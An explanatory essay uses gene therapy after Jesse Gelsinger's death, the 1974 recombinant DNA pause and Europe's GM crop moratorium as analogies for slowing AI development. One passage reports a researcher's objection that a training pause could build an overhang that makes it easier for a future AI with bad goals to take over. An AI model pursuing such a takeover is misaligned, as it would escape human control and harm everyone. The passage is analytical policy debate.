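# Gene therapy, GM crops and other technology backlashes as analogies for AI

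## How past backlashes are used in arguments about AI

A technology backlash occurs when public, political or professional opinion turns against a technology and reduces its funding, development or use. Gene therapy went through one after a patient died in an American trial in 1999, and genetically modified (GM) crops faced one in Europe at about the same time. People who argue about artificial intelligence cite both, along with nuclear power and other technologies that societies have held back, because they want to know what would follow a serious AI accident. Such an accident might delay AI's benefits for some years, prevent them permanently, or hardly affect them.

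Technological restraint is a broader idea than backlash. It means holding back, by law, custom or choice, a technology that someone has an incentive to pursue. Scientists can do this to their own work before the public has heard of it. A trigger event quickly shifts opinion on a technology, whether or not the technology caused it, so a food scare with no link to GM crops can still be a trigger event for them. A warning shot is an incident that the technology did cause and that shows it could do much greater harm. An AI accident could be a trigger event, a warning shot or both. It could frighten people without revealing any larger danger, or reveal one and go almost unnoticed.

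Nuclear technology is the usual comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, with nuclear weapons as the main parallel. Civil nuclear power is the closer example of a backlash. The research group AI Impacts traces resistance to it from 1964, when developers dropped a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California, through an Italian referendum in 1987, to Germany's decision in 2011 to shut its reactors. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts estimates the value forgone at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The nuclear-armed states kept their weapons throughout, so opposition held back the peaceful use of the technology more than the dangerous one.

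### The warning that backlash destroys benefits

Some people cite these histories as losses that the AI field should avoid. In 2017 researchers warned in the Guardian that AI risked a "GM-style" public backlash. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili, then the newly elected president of the British Science Association, gave a similar warning at a press event in September 2018. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) quotes him on the "real danger" of a backlash "potentially similar to the one we had with GM".

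Al-Khalili reasoned that regulation might come too late, that the public sector would then fail to use AI to its full potential, and that inequality might grow as a result. None of this depended on an accident. The proposed remedies were public engagement, which would push politicians to act, and government spending on skills. This early version of the GM comparison was therefore an argument for regulating sooner. It was also only a forecast, and Laursen could cite only slight signs of trouble: a British supermarket and some Chinese restaurants had got rid of robots that put customers off.

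### Grace's argument that restraint is possible

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, drew the opposite lesson from much the same history in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 22 December 2022). The essay was written for people who feared that AI might cause human extinction but had barely considered slowing it down. Grace collected many of their reasons and used the historical section to answer one of them, the rarely stated assumption that slowing a technology would be "a radical and unheard-of move". Slowing down, in the essay, includes reducing the general pace of AI progress, shifting effort away from the riskiest work, and halting some kinds of work until people can be confident that they are safe.

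People do not build every technology they could. Nobody builds a machine that spreads caviar on roads, for example, because nobody would gain from it. If a kind of AI would very probably destroy everyone, including its makers, Grace argues that it belongs in the same category and that nobody has a strong economic incentive to build it. People could still build it by mistake, or knowingly if the harm were distant and the scientific glory immediate. Grace therefore needs examples where the incentive was real, and lists technologies that have, by Grace's guess, substantial economic value, but whose research or uptake has been drastically slowed by concerns about safety or ethics.

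Grace adds an example of unintended delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace argues that if such a large incentive could have no effect for a decade, economic forces must be weaker than people commonly think, and people must have real choices about technology.

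One objection to slowing down AI in the United States is that China or some less careful company will go ahead. Grace replies that a great deal of coordination needs no treaty. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who find them beautiful, because it is not customary. Grace has the impression that countries with quite different cultures have converged on similar caution about many of the technologies the essay lists, but the essay gives no count of the countries or the laws.

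Grace also doubts that AI is an arms race in the strict sense, and uses a simple game to explain why. Two players each decide whether to build. A player gives up 1 unit to build, and one who builds alone takes the other's 10, so each does better by building, whatever the other does. The best choice changes if there is a 50% chance that building, by one player or both, destroys everything they own. If the other player abstains, a player loses 1 on average by building and nothing by abstaining. If the other builds, a player loses 6 on average by building and 10 by abstaining. Each player's best choice is therefore to copy the other. With the same stakes, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and abstaining is always better if it is above 90%. Grace acknowledges making up the numbers, but the game's structure matters for the historical argument because whether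 AI resembles the technologies on the list depends partly on how likely governments and companies think disaster is, which they can't learn from past cases.

Grace concludes only that a first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be "probably", and that the idea deserves serious thought before anyone rejects it. By October 2026 some leaders of the AI race were themselves asking for a slowdown. Fountain (2026), in the radio report *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, raised the geneticists' example as a possible guide for them. The report described their difficulty as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

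### Three entries on the list

Grace's list has ten substantive entries of very different sizes. They include medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, GM food, gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population), early recombinant DNA work, nuclear and biological weapons, human cloning, the genetic manipulation of humans, new recreational drugs and geoengineering. The later entries are looser. One is "much of science about humans", based on a survey for which Grace estimates that ethics and data rules added perhaps more than half of the effort. Another is any useful work left undone in fields that respectable scientists find embarrassing. The list does not mention gene therapy or Jesse Gelsinger, the 18-year-old who died in the 1999 trial.

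According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though it caused 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. That death toll does not measure the ban's effect, because nobody can say whether a vaccine tested in 1980 would have worked, and the American rule did not bind other countries. AI Impacts has studied a related case, challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that forgoing these trials during the Covid-19 pandemic lost 100,000 to a million lives.

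The recombinant DNA pause was far shorter, and scientists imposed it on themselves. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have combined from different sources. Some researchers were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace says someone then realised that a cancer-causing strain could spread from person to person and become a global disaster. In the summer of 1974, a group of researchers published a letter asking colleagues to suspend the work. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) describes this appeal as the first of its kind in science.

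The halt was voluntary and lasted less than a year. In 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide whether to lift it. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, they estimated the risks of different experiments, matched safety guidelines to those risks and agreed that research should continue. Grace recalls that the most dangerous class of experiments stayed off limits.

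The Asilomar conference is the favourite precedent for a pause in AI. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites an earlier study by Grace that found similar concerns in genetic engineering and AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. The conference fits the warning about backlash equally well. Quartz reports that one scientist there argued that if researchers did nothing, they would bring on a public backlash, government interference or legislation. On that view, restraint would help prevent these outcomes, but it did not keep the public calm. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers, who covered the conference as a journalist, recalls the mayor of Cambridge warning of bioengineered "monsters".

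There are reasons to be careful with this precedent. Paul Berg, who helped organise the conference, observed that scientists there admitted the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. Grace is unsure how dangerous any of the work was. In the same interview, Grace suggests that a technology is easier to slow before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it the following year. AI companies already have many products on the market, while recombinant DNA had none in 1974.

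Human germline editing, the third case, means changing the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Grace treats it as the best example of countries converging on restraint without a treaty, because it could make a country more competitive and yet countries barely pursue it. When He Jiankui, a scientist in China, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, the Chinese authorities imprisoned him. No single body imposed this restraint, and countries have not generally abandoned it. The phrase "without explicit coordination" is slightly too strong, because a 1997 Council of Europe convention forbids such changes in the countries that have ratified it. The United States and China have not, so Grace's main point stands. It is less clear how much temptation countries have had to resist. If parents and governments see little to gain from editing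 embryos with present methods, this case is closer to the caviar machine than to a valuable technology that countries gave up.

### Objections to the list

The three cases suggest that the list mixes very different things. The strep A rule was a ban. Covid-19 vaccines were slowed by ordinary trial procedures, though no one wanted to delay them. Research on intelligence suffers from stigma. Grace would not be much troubled by this objection, since Grace writes that regulators and a disapproving public can slow a broad field without understanding it, and that ignorant regulations "do just fine at that every day". That may be enough to slow AI in general. Stopping only the dangerous systems requires something more like Asilomar's graded rules, and the list has few examples of those.

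Grace also looked specifically for cases of restraint, so the list does not count technologies that spread despite opposition and cannot show how often opposition succeeds. A handful of sound cases is enough to show that slowing a technology has happened before, but not that it is likely to work for AI.

Other readers accepted the history but disagreed with the lesson Grace drew from it. They pointed out that many of the technologies on the list could have done a great deal of good, and that past restraint may have been a mistake. One, who thought highly of the essay, argued that technological progress has done so much for humanity that there should be a strong presumption against stopping almost any of it. Grace partly concedes the point, writing of "probably-excessive caution", and the strep A example is persuasive only if the vaccine was worth having. The reply is that a person can favour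 technology and still choose between technologies, and that one likely to kill everybody is not progress. The disagreement is therefore about AI, and the history does little to settle it. Someone who thinks the danger is small will read Grace's list as a record of lost benefits, which is how Al-Khalili read the story of GM.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, specific to AI, in a comment on a draft of the essay. He said that slowing down could make it easier for a future AI system with bad goals to take over. If companies stopped training larger models for five years, chips would still get cheaper and researchers would still find more efficient methods. When the pause ended, somebody could make all at once the progress that would otherwise have come in steps, and society would have less time to notice problems along the way. People in the field call this stored-up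 potential an overhang. Shah also worried that limits on computing power might restrict the companies that admit to building very powerful AI and employ safety teams, but miss those that say they are only making useful tools.

Grace's essay already lists smoother progress as a possible reason for going fast now, calls it plausible, and says the considerations could go either way. Grace counters that each year of delay gives safety researchers another year of work and allows time for geopolitics and public opinion to change. Public opinion can move very quickly, as it did in February 2020. Grace also suspects that regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more than a year or two. The historical cases are little help here. The strep A ban could end without the hazard Shah describes, because a thirty-year gap in trials did not make a later vaccine more dangerous.

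### GM crops and Gelsinger as comparisons

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has since tried to study such cases more rigorously. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back over harms that would not have fallen directly on them. This test is stricter than the one in Grace's essay, because it excludes a company that drops a product for fear of losing its own customers. As of October 2023, AI Impacts listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. GMOs (genetically modified organisms, the wider legal term) and human genetic engineering were among the plausible cases it had not investigated, so it had no case study to support the GM entry on Grace's list.

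GM is a better documented comparison for AI than gene therapy, because Al-Khalili and the researchers in the Guardian made it explicitly. Gelsinger's name comes up mainly in arguments about medicine. BioEdge's *Will stem cells follow gene therapy into the wilderness?* recounts how James Wilson, who led the trial, used the episode to warn stem cell researchers that they were on the same track. Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026) returns to the episode in asking whether doctors should first test risky treatments on patients whose conditions are not fatal.

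*An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) comes closest to making a comparison with AI, drawing on genetics for ways to govern algorithms. It opens with the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, who sued OpenAI on the ground that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide. The case resembles Gelsinger's in that a teenager died and his family held the developers of a new technology responsible. But the paper is about how to govern AI, and a similarity in how the two cases began is little evidence of whether research would stall afterwards.

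## Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often a working copy of a gene that the patient lacks. The usual carrier is a viral vector, which researchers make from a virus by removing the genes that might cause disease and adding the one they want to deliver. The patient's immune system may still recognise and attack the virus's outer shell, the capsid. Trials in patients began in 1989. Over the next ten years doctors treated almost 4,000 people in about 500 trials, "with virtually no success", according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*.

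### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot properly clear ammonia from the blood. The severe form often kills babies within a month. Gelsinger managed his with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day, but in December 1998 he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator. He recovered, and by 1999 his doctors considered the disease under control.

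Gelsinger could expect no medical benefit from the trial, which tested only whether rising doses of a vector were safe. The long-term aim was to treat newborns. Steinbrook explains in *The Gelsinger Case* that the researchers had first planned to test the vector on dying infants. They switched to adults with mild disease because adults could consent for themselves, and because side effects would be hard to spot in a baby who was already dying. Steinbrook thinks both choices are defensible but open to criticism.

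The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which grew out of the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA work, approved the plan in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Some members disliked using mildly ill volunteers and infusing large amounts of virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. They later switched back to the liver at the FDA's request, and nobody told the committee.

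The vector was an adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds. Gelsinger was the 18th and last participant and the second to receive the highest dose, 600 billion particles per kilogram of body weight. The first person to receive that dose had no life-threatening side effects. On 13 September 1999 doctors infused about 38 trillion particles into the artery that feeds Gelsinger's liver. About 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced. His immune system then reacted violently throughout his body, his blood clotted abnormally and his organs failed. He died on 17 September, 98 hours after the infusion.

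The autopsy found large amounts of the vector in Gelsinger's spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow as well as his liver. NIH scientists suggested that the dose had filled the liver's receptors and the rest had spread through his body. That does not explain why the previous person on the same dose survived. James Wilson, who led the research, came to believe that an earlier infection had left Gelsinger with antibodies that made the reaction worse. In Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), Wilson admits that he can't prove it, because none of the blood samples taken before treatment remain.

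### What investigators found

The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) sets out the agency's case against Wilson. The trial's rules required the researchers to stop if a single patient had a severe (grade III) reaction. At least two had severe rises in liver enzymes, but the trial continued. Wilson had also agreed with the FDA in 1996 that men could join a dose group only as its third member, because men with the disorder may be more fragile. Gelsinger was the second in his group. His ammonia level was acceptable when he enrolled but too high just before the infusion three months later. On 9 August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson wrote to Penn's ethics board that "all participants have remained well".

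The best-known failing is that the researchers left monkey deaths out of the consent form. Some monkeys had died of clotting and liver failure after receiving the vector. The omission is a little less damning because the fatal dose was about 15 times Gelsinger's, monkeys given his dose had only minor liver damage, and the form did warn of life-threatening liver inflammation. Still, a volunteer with nothing to gain might well have wanted to know about the deaths. Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the doctors until December 1999, when he learned at a public meeting that the treatment had never worked in a human.

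Wilson also had a financial interest in Genovo, a company he had helped found that had rights to market his discoveries. He and his family held a 30% non-voting stake, and Genovo gave his institute more than $4 million a year. Penn had reviewed the conflict in 1995 and allowed it with some limits. The consent form disclosed the interest in one sentence, which was unusual at the time, but did not indicate its size. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision, and none of the six violations cited by the FDA concerned money.

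The investigation soon spread to other trials. According to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), 691 volunteers had died or fallen ill in gene therapy experiments, and researchers had promptly reported only 39 of these cases. Biopolitical Times' *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger's Death?* (2019) traces these much-quoted figures to a Washington Post story of 31 January 2000. Two days after that story, NIH official Amy Patterson confirmed to a Senate subcommittee that many investigators had been under-reporting, but she did not give the figures (*Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*, 2000).

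California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* describes the 691 as serious adverse events, and one volunteer can have several. By March 2000 the NIH had raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970, according to California Healthline's *Human Trials*. Patterson told the senators that most of the events came from the patients' existing diseases, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects such as fever. The NIH wanted immediate reports of every serious event, whereas the FDA required rapid reports only of unexpected ones associated with the treatment, so a researcher could follow the FDA's rule and still break the NIH's. The failure to report was very widespread, but this does not mean that gene therapy had secretly injured 652 people. Some of the late reports were still alarming. In one cancer trial, three of the first six participants had died, and the NIH had not known that the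 trial was suspended.

### Sanctions and new rules

The FDA stopped all trials at Wilson's institute in January 2000. Penn ended clinical work there in May and closed the institute in 2002. Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within two months for an undisclosed sum. The Justice Department reached its settlements in February 2005. *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2005) reproduces the terms. Penn paid $517,496 and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, a partner in the trial, paid $514,622 over alleged false statements to funders and regulators. Neither the institutions nor the researchers admitted the allegations. Wilson, who had not worked with human subjects since January 2000, agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for another five years. Two colleagues accepted lighter restrictions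 for three years.

Oversight of other researchers also became stricter. In NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a working group recommended that nobody enter a gene therapy trial until the advisory committee had finished reviewing it. Some patients had been treated before the committee discussed their trials. The FDA increased its inspections and began passing adverse event reports to the NIH every week. In 2004 the two agencies opened a public database of trials. Penn barred researchers from testing products in which they held a significant stake, except in compelling circumstances. But by July 2000 the advisory committee had narrowed its demands and wanted immediate reports only of serious events related to the therapy, according to BioCentury's *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events* (2000).

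American regulators restricted some trials but did not stop gene therapy or the use of adenovirus. In October 1999 the FDA placed clinical holds on two cancer trials that also put high doses of adenovirus into the liver. An NIH group then reviewed more than 70 adenovirus trials with over 1,200 participants and recommended that adenovirus trials continue with greater caution. On 1 May 2000 the FDA still had 206 active applications for gene therapy testing.

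### Did the field stall for a decade?

The title of Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) is the usual summary of what followed Gelsinger's death, and many scientists remember it that way. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, told Distillations that the field mostly went away "for at least a decade". Guangping Gao, who worked on vectors at Penn at the time, recalls a "five-to-10-year dark age". Jude Samulski, another vector researcher, avoided the words "gene therapy" in the mid-2000s and told people he worked on "biological nanoparticles".

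Gene therapy trials continued, however, through the supposed lost decade after Gelsinger's death. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted 2,335 trials worldwide from 1989 to 2015, by the year in which each began or won approval. The annual number peaked at 117 in 1999, the year Gelsinger died, and reached 120 in 2008. It fell between 2009 and 2012, then climbed to 163 in 2015. About 500 of the trials date from the 1990s and 521 from 2012 to 2015, which leaves roughly 1,300 for the years between.

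| Period | Trials worldwide | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1999 | about 500 | about 45 |
| 2000–2011 | about 1,300 | about 110 |
| 2012–2015 | 521 | 130 |

The middle row combines two sources, but only a very large error would change the result. Even if there had been 700 trials before 2000, the average for the next twelve years would be above 90 a year. Researchers therefore kept starting trials at about twice the average rate of the 1990s, but the annual total no longer grew as it had up to 1999, when it reached 117. Hanna and colleagues attribute the dips to published reports of adverse events, but they do not test this, and the fall after 2008 came nearly ten years after Gelsinger's death and just after a financial crisis.

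However, about 95% of these trials were in early phases, so the number of new trials could have stayed steady while the field made very little progress towards a usable treatment. Some 64% were for cancer and only 10% for single-gene disorders such as OTC deficiency. Samulski and Gao worked on vectors used for inherited diseases, a smaller area that could have suffered badly without much change in the total. Funding may also have fallen more than the number of trials did. Live Science reports that public and private funding dried up, and Science News mentions funding cuts, but neither gives an amount. Some investors were still interested in August 2000, when a Seattle company agreed to buy Genovo. Wilson was to receive stock then worth about $13.5 million, though its value later fell sharply.

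"Stalled for a decade" is thus wrong for clinical research as a whole, though it fairly describes the field's reputation and perhaps work on inherited disease in the United States and Europe. It also leaves out China, which approved Gendicine, a gene therapy for head and neck cancer, in 2003, four years after Gelsinger's death. According to *DNA as Therapeutics* (Saraswat, Soni and colleagues, 2009), Gendicine uses an adenovirus, the same type of vector that killed Gelsinger.

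### The leukaemia cases

The slump was also partly due to leukaemia among children treated for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), who are born without a working immune system. Researchers in Europe took bone marrow cells from these children, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene and returned the cells. The treatment worked, and in July 2000 the NIH's working group cited such results as some of the most promising in the field. But between 2002 and 2004, five of 20 treated children developed leukaemia, and one died.

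The mechanism was unrelated to the one that killed Gelsinger. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the patient's own DNA. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* (Uddin, Rudin and Sen, 2020) reports that the added gene had landed at *LMO2*, a gene that can cause cancer when disturbed. In January 2003 the FDA halted American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. No order after Gelsinger's death had covered a whole class of trials, but the FDA eased this one in April. Other precautions lasted longer. Maria Grazia Roncarolo's team in Milan, testing a therapy for another form of SCID, had permission to enrol only one patient at a time and took eight years to treat 14.

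Gelsinger's death had already done some damage by then. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *For Gelsingers, closure is finally at hand* (2000) reported that in November 2000 Dusty Miller, a researcher in Seattle, expected gene therapy to remain "hampered". After 2002 the effects of the death are very hard to separate from those of the leukaemias, and most scientists' recollections don't distinguish them. The leukaemias may well have done more to prolong the slump, because they occurred in patients given the treatment that had worked best. Without them, the SCID results might have restored confidence within three or four years of Gelsinger's death.

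### Was a fall coming anyway?

Wilson thinks the field was going to run into difficulty regardless, and in the 2009 interview he called the death "a precipitating event". He has an obvious interest in this view, but there is good evidence for it. An NIH review in 1995 had found serious problems in every basic aspect of gene therapy, including all the available vectors. By February 2000 only three of the 372 trials registered with the NIH had reached phase III, the large trials that test whether a treatment works. The leukaemias also came from a technique that other researchers were already using, so they would probably have happened even if Gelsinger had never joined the trial.

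Gene therapy's immaturity explains why cures were slow, but not why a scientist would hide the name of his field or why Penn closed an institute. Those were responses to a healthy-looking teenager's death and to the conduct that investigators uncovered. Wilson says he would not have run the trial had he known what he knew ten years later. The backlash probably added some years to a delay that would have happened anyway, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

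### How gene therapy recovered

Gelsinger's death redirected some gene therapy research as well as discouraging it. In 1996 Samulski had already published evidence that a safer vector, adeno-associated virus (AAV), could keep a delivered gene working for an animal's whole life. AAV is not known to cause disease in humans. After Gelsinger's death, Wilson chose to make safe vectors more efficient rather than try to make efficient ones safer, and he turned to AAV. By 2009 his laboratory, with a grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, had identified 120 new AAV vectors and sent them to 700 investigators.

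Gene therapy also had support from parents of sick children, who came to researchers' offices asking for help and funded foundations that, in Samulski's account, kept laboratories running. European shoppers had no comparable reason to want GM crops. In 2009 Roncarolo's team reported treating SCID with a retrovirus without causing leukaemia, which showed that even the discredited vector could be used safely in some conditions.

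The European Union approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Hanna and colleagues believe this encouraged investors. The number of trials did rise from 2012, though the timing alone can't prove they are right. Glybera was not a commercial success. Its maker wanted about €1.11 million per patient, and the French health authority declined to recommend it. In December 2017 the FDA approved its first AAV gene therapy, Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness. Scientists successfully treated OTC deficiency itself with gene therapy in 2021.

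### Deaths and clinical holds since 2025

A recent death closely resembles Gelsinger's. In September 2025 a girl under four received CAP-002, an AAV therapy from the American company Capsida for a rare brain disorder. She was the first and only patient in the trial, and she died of brain swelling about 65 hours later. Capsida had altered the capsid so that the vector could pass from the blood into the brain. Her dose was about half the highest tested in animals, and those animals had seemed well months later. According to Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), a Chinese account of the case report that doctors published on 2 December 2026, researchers then repeated the monkey study with a higher dose, different preventive drugs and brain examinations after three days. This time they found swelling, and one monkey died.

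In May 2026 Capsida closed the trial. It also closed a Parkinson's disease trial that had not yet treated anyone, because both therapies used the same capsid. Other companies' AAV trials could continue. The foundation for families affected by the girl's disorder said that their need for a treatment was as urgent as before.

The FDA has been similarly selective. Two patients died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving Elevidys, a therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In November the agency added its strongest warning and restricted the product to patients who can still walk, but left it on the market. Alvarado (2026), in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, reports that investigators found masses, probably benign, on the spines of five patients who had received RGX-121, Regenxbio's therapy for the inherited disorder Hunter syndrome, three to six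 years earlier. None of the five had symptoms, but the FDA imposed a hold in August, its second on the therapy in 2026. It had also rejected the company's application for approval.

A death in China shows that disclosure can still fail. A six-year-old girl died about a week after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a developmental disorder in March 2025. Her parents had reportedly paid about €700,000, and doctors may not have fully explained the risks to them. According to Gesund.at's *Gentherapie im Fokus* (2026), the scientist responsible later published the animal research in *Nature* without mentioning her death. As in 1999, journalists disclosed what researchers had not, and the public learned of the death in 2026 from the journal *Science* and the blog Retraction Watch.

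None of these cases has stopped the field. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*, an overview from 2026, counts a dozen FDA-approved gene therapies for inherited diseases and lists the approval of Regeneron's treatment for hearing loss among recent developments. The FDA has asked developers for more safety data, while also outlining faster routes for therapies made for a single patient. Its formal orders in 1999 were also narrow, but many laboratories and funders backed away from gene therapy altogether at that time, when it had almost no successes. Companies now have working products, and some of their worst problems are commercial. BioMarin, for example, withdrew its haemophilia gene therapy after slow sales.

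## GM crops in Europe after 1998

A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering, usually by adding a gene from another species. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, although nobody had shown that one had killed or seriously harmed anyone. The halt lasted more than five years, and most European countries still grow no GM crops. Gene therapy recovered far better from its own backlash, even though it had killed a patient.

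### How opposition grew without a disaster

Environmental groups and Green parties questioned genetic engineering throughout the 1980s, but most Europeans had barely heard of it. The first products caused little controversy. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It carried a clear label, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well.

The mood changed within about three years. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably infected people, after ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Ships carrying the first American GM soya reached Europe later that year. Exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and many processed foods contain soya, so food companies could not easily avoid the GM beans. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the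 sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. BSE gave people a good reason to distrust officials who vouched for a new food, and Dolly made it seem that biologists were interfering with nature in other ways too, although neither BSE nor cloning had anything to do with GM crops.

Newspapers adopted the word "Frankenfoods" and wrote more about risks than benefits. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist working in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. This was the closest thing opponents had to a warning shot, but in 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged the experiments flawed.

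In the European Commission's Eurobarometer polls, opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. These percentages leave out people with no settled view, so opponents were a smaller share of the whole public. The first survey took place in the autumn of 1996, some months after the BSE announcement, so the later rise can't be an immediate reaction to it. About half of the French and Greeks who had an opinion were already against GM food before the news of Dolly the cloned sheep. The trigger events probably strengthened an existing suspicion, though two polls three years apart cannot separate their effect from that of newspapers and campaigners.

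Shoppers also had little reason to defend GM food. Companies had designed the main crops for farmers. Some soya could survive a weedkiller, and some maize made its own insecticide. The food was no tastier or healthier, and any saving was usually too small to notice.

The protests were small. Activists occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, and others undressed at the World Food Summit, but there seem to have been no marches of tens of thousands of people. The industry they opposed was growing fast. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and in 1998 Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. But the campaigners had the support of consumer groups, religious groups and many farmers, and Green parties joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998.

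Individual governments and companies acted against GM products before the EU did. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997 although the EU had just approved it. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, Britain's major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. A supermarket lost very little by switching suppliers, and it risked losing customers if it was the last to switch.

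### How five governments stopped approvals

No law ordered the halt in approvals, so people call it a de facto moratorium. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, describes the procedure in which applications got stuck, which had no overall deadline. A company first applied to one country's authority, which assessed the product. If other countries objected and could not settle the matter, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national representatives. The committee needed a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of votes, weighted roughly by country size. If it failed, ministers in the Council had three months to try under the same voting rule. After that, the Commission could approve the product itself, and the first country's authority then had to give written consent.

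In June 1999 environment ministers agreed to tighten the EU's 1990 law on releasing GMOs. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg thought the compromise too weak. They declared that they would act to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had full rules on labelling and traceability, the ability to track a GM ingredient through the supply chain. A decision then needed 62 of the 87 votes held by the EU's 15 members. The five governments had 30 votes, more than the 26 needed to prevent a majority.

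Those votes could only keep ministers from reaching a decision, not reject a product. The Commission then had the power to approve the product, but for several years it did not do so. Governments also kept asking companies for more information, and some national authorities withheld their consent from products that had passed every other stage. Wüger notes that the Commission also did not take countries to court over their bans on approved crops, although its own reviews had found none of the bans justified.

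After approvals resumed, the Council still could not agree, and the Commission approved products on its own. The minority had therefore succeeded earlier mainly because the Commission was unwilling to overrule it.

### New rules and the first approval

The EU met the five governments' conditions in stages. A stricter law on releasing GMOs replaced the old one in October 2002. Rules on GM food and feed, and on labelling and traceability, followed in September 2003 and took effect the next April. By then, many companies had come to favour common European rules because the alternative was a patchwork of national ones. In May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweet maize called Bt11, the first new GM product it had approved since 1998. Companies could import the maize as food, but European farmers could not grow it.

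The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a panel of three experts published its ruling on 29 September 2006. According to the WTO (2006), the panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003. The EU had "categorically denied" that one existed. Other accounts often date the moratorium from 1998 to 2004, counting from the last approval before the halt to the first one after it. The panel counted from the month of the five governments' declaration to the month the WTO set up the panel, which was the end of the period it examined, not the date approvals resumed.

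### What the WTO panel decided

The panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay". WTO members may require approval for new foods, but they must complete the procedure without unjustified delay. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications the three countries listed. It rejected their other claims against the moratorium, including that the EU had failed to base it on a risk assessment.

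Months before the final ruling, Wüger had explained that if the panel treated the moratorium as a safety measure in its own right, the EU would have to produce scientific evidence of risks that justified holding up all GM products. The panel would then have been drawn into the argument over whether GM food is safe. Instead, it treated the moratorium as a slow procedure and ruled only on the delay. Agence France-Presse's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* (2006) quotes the interim ruling, in which the panel said it "did not examine whether biotech products in general are safe or not". The decision is therefore not evidence that GM food is either safe or dangerous.

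The panel was harder on the nine bans by six countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) on products the EU had already approved. It found that none rested on a proper risk assessment, so it presumed that the countries lacked sufficient scientific evidence. Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, from a farmers' group that supports GM crops, stresses that the EU's approval process had found the risks acceptable. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a campaign briefing on the interim report, notes that the complaining countries had not challenged the EU law that permitted such bans. Both points are correct. A country could still restrict a GM crop, but it needed a better scientific case than these six offered.

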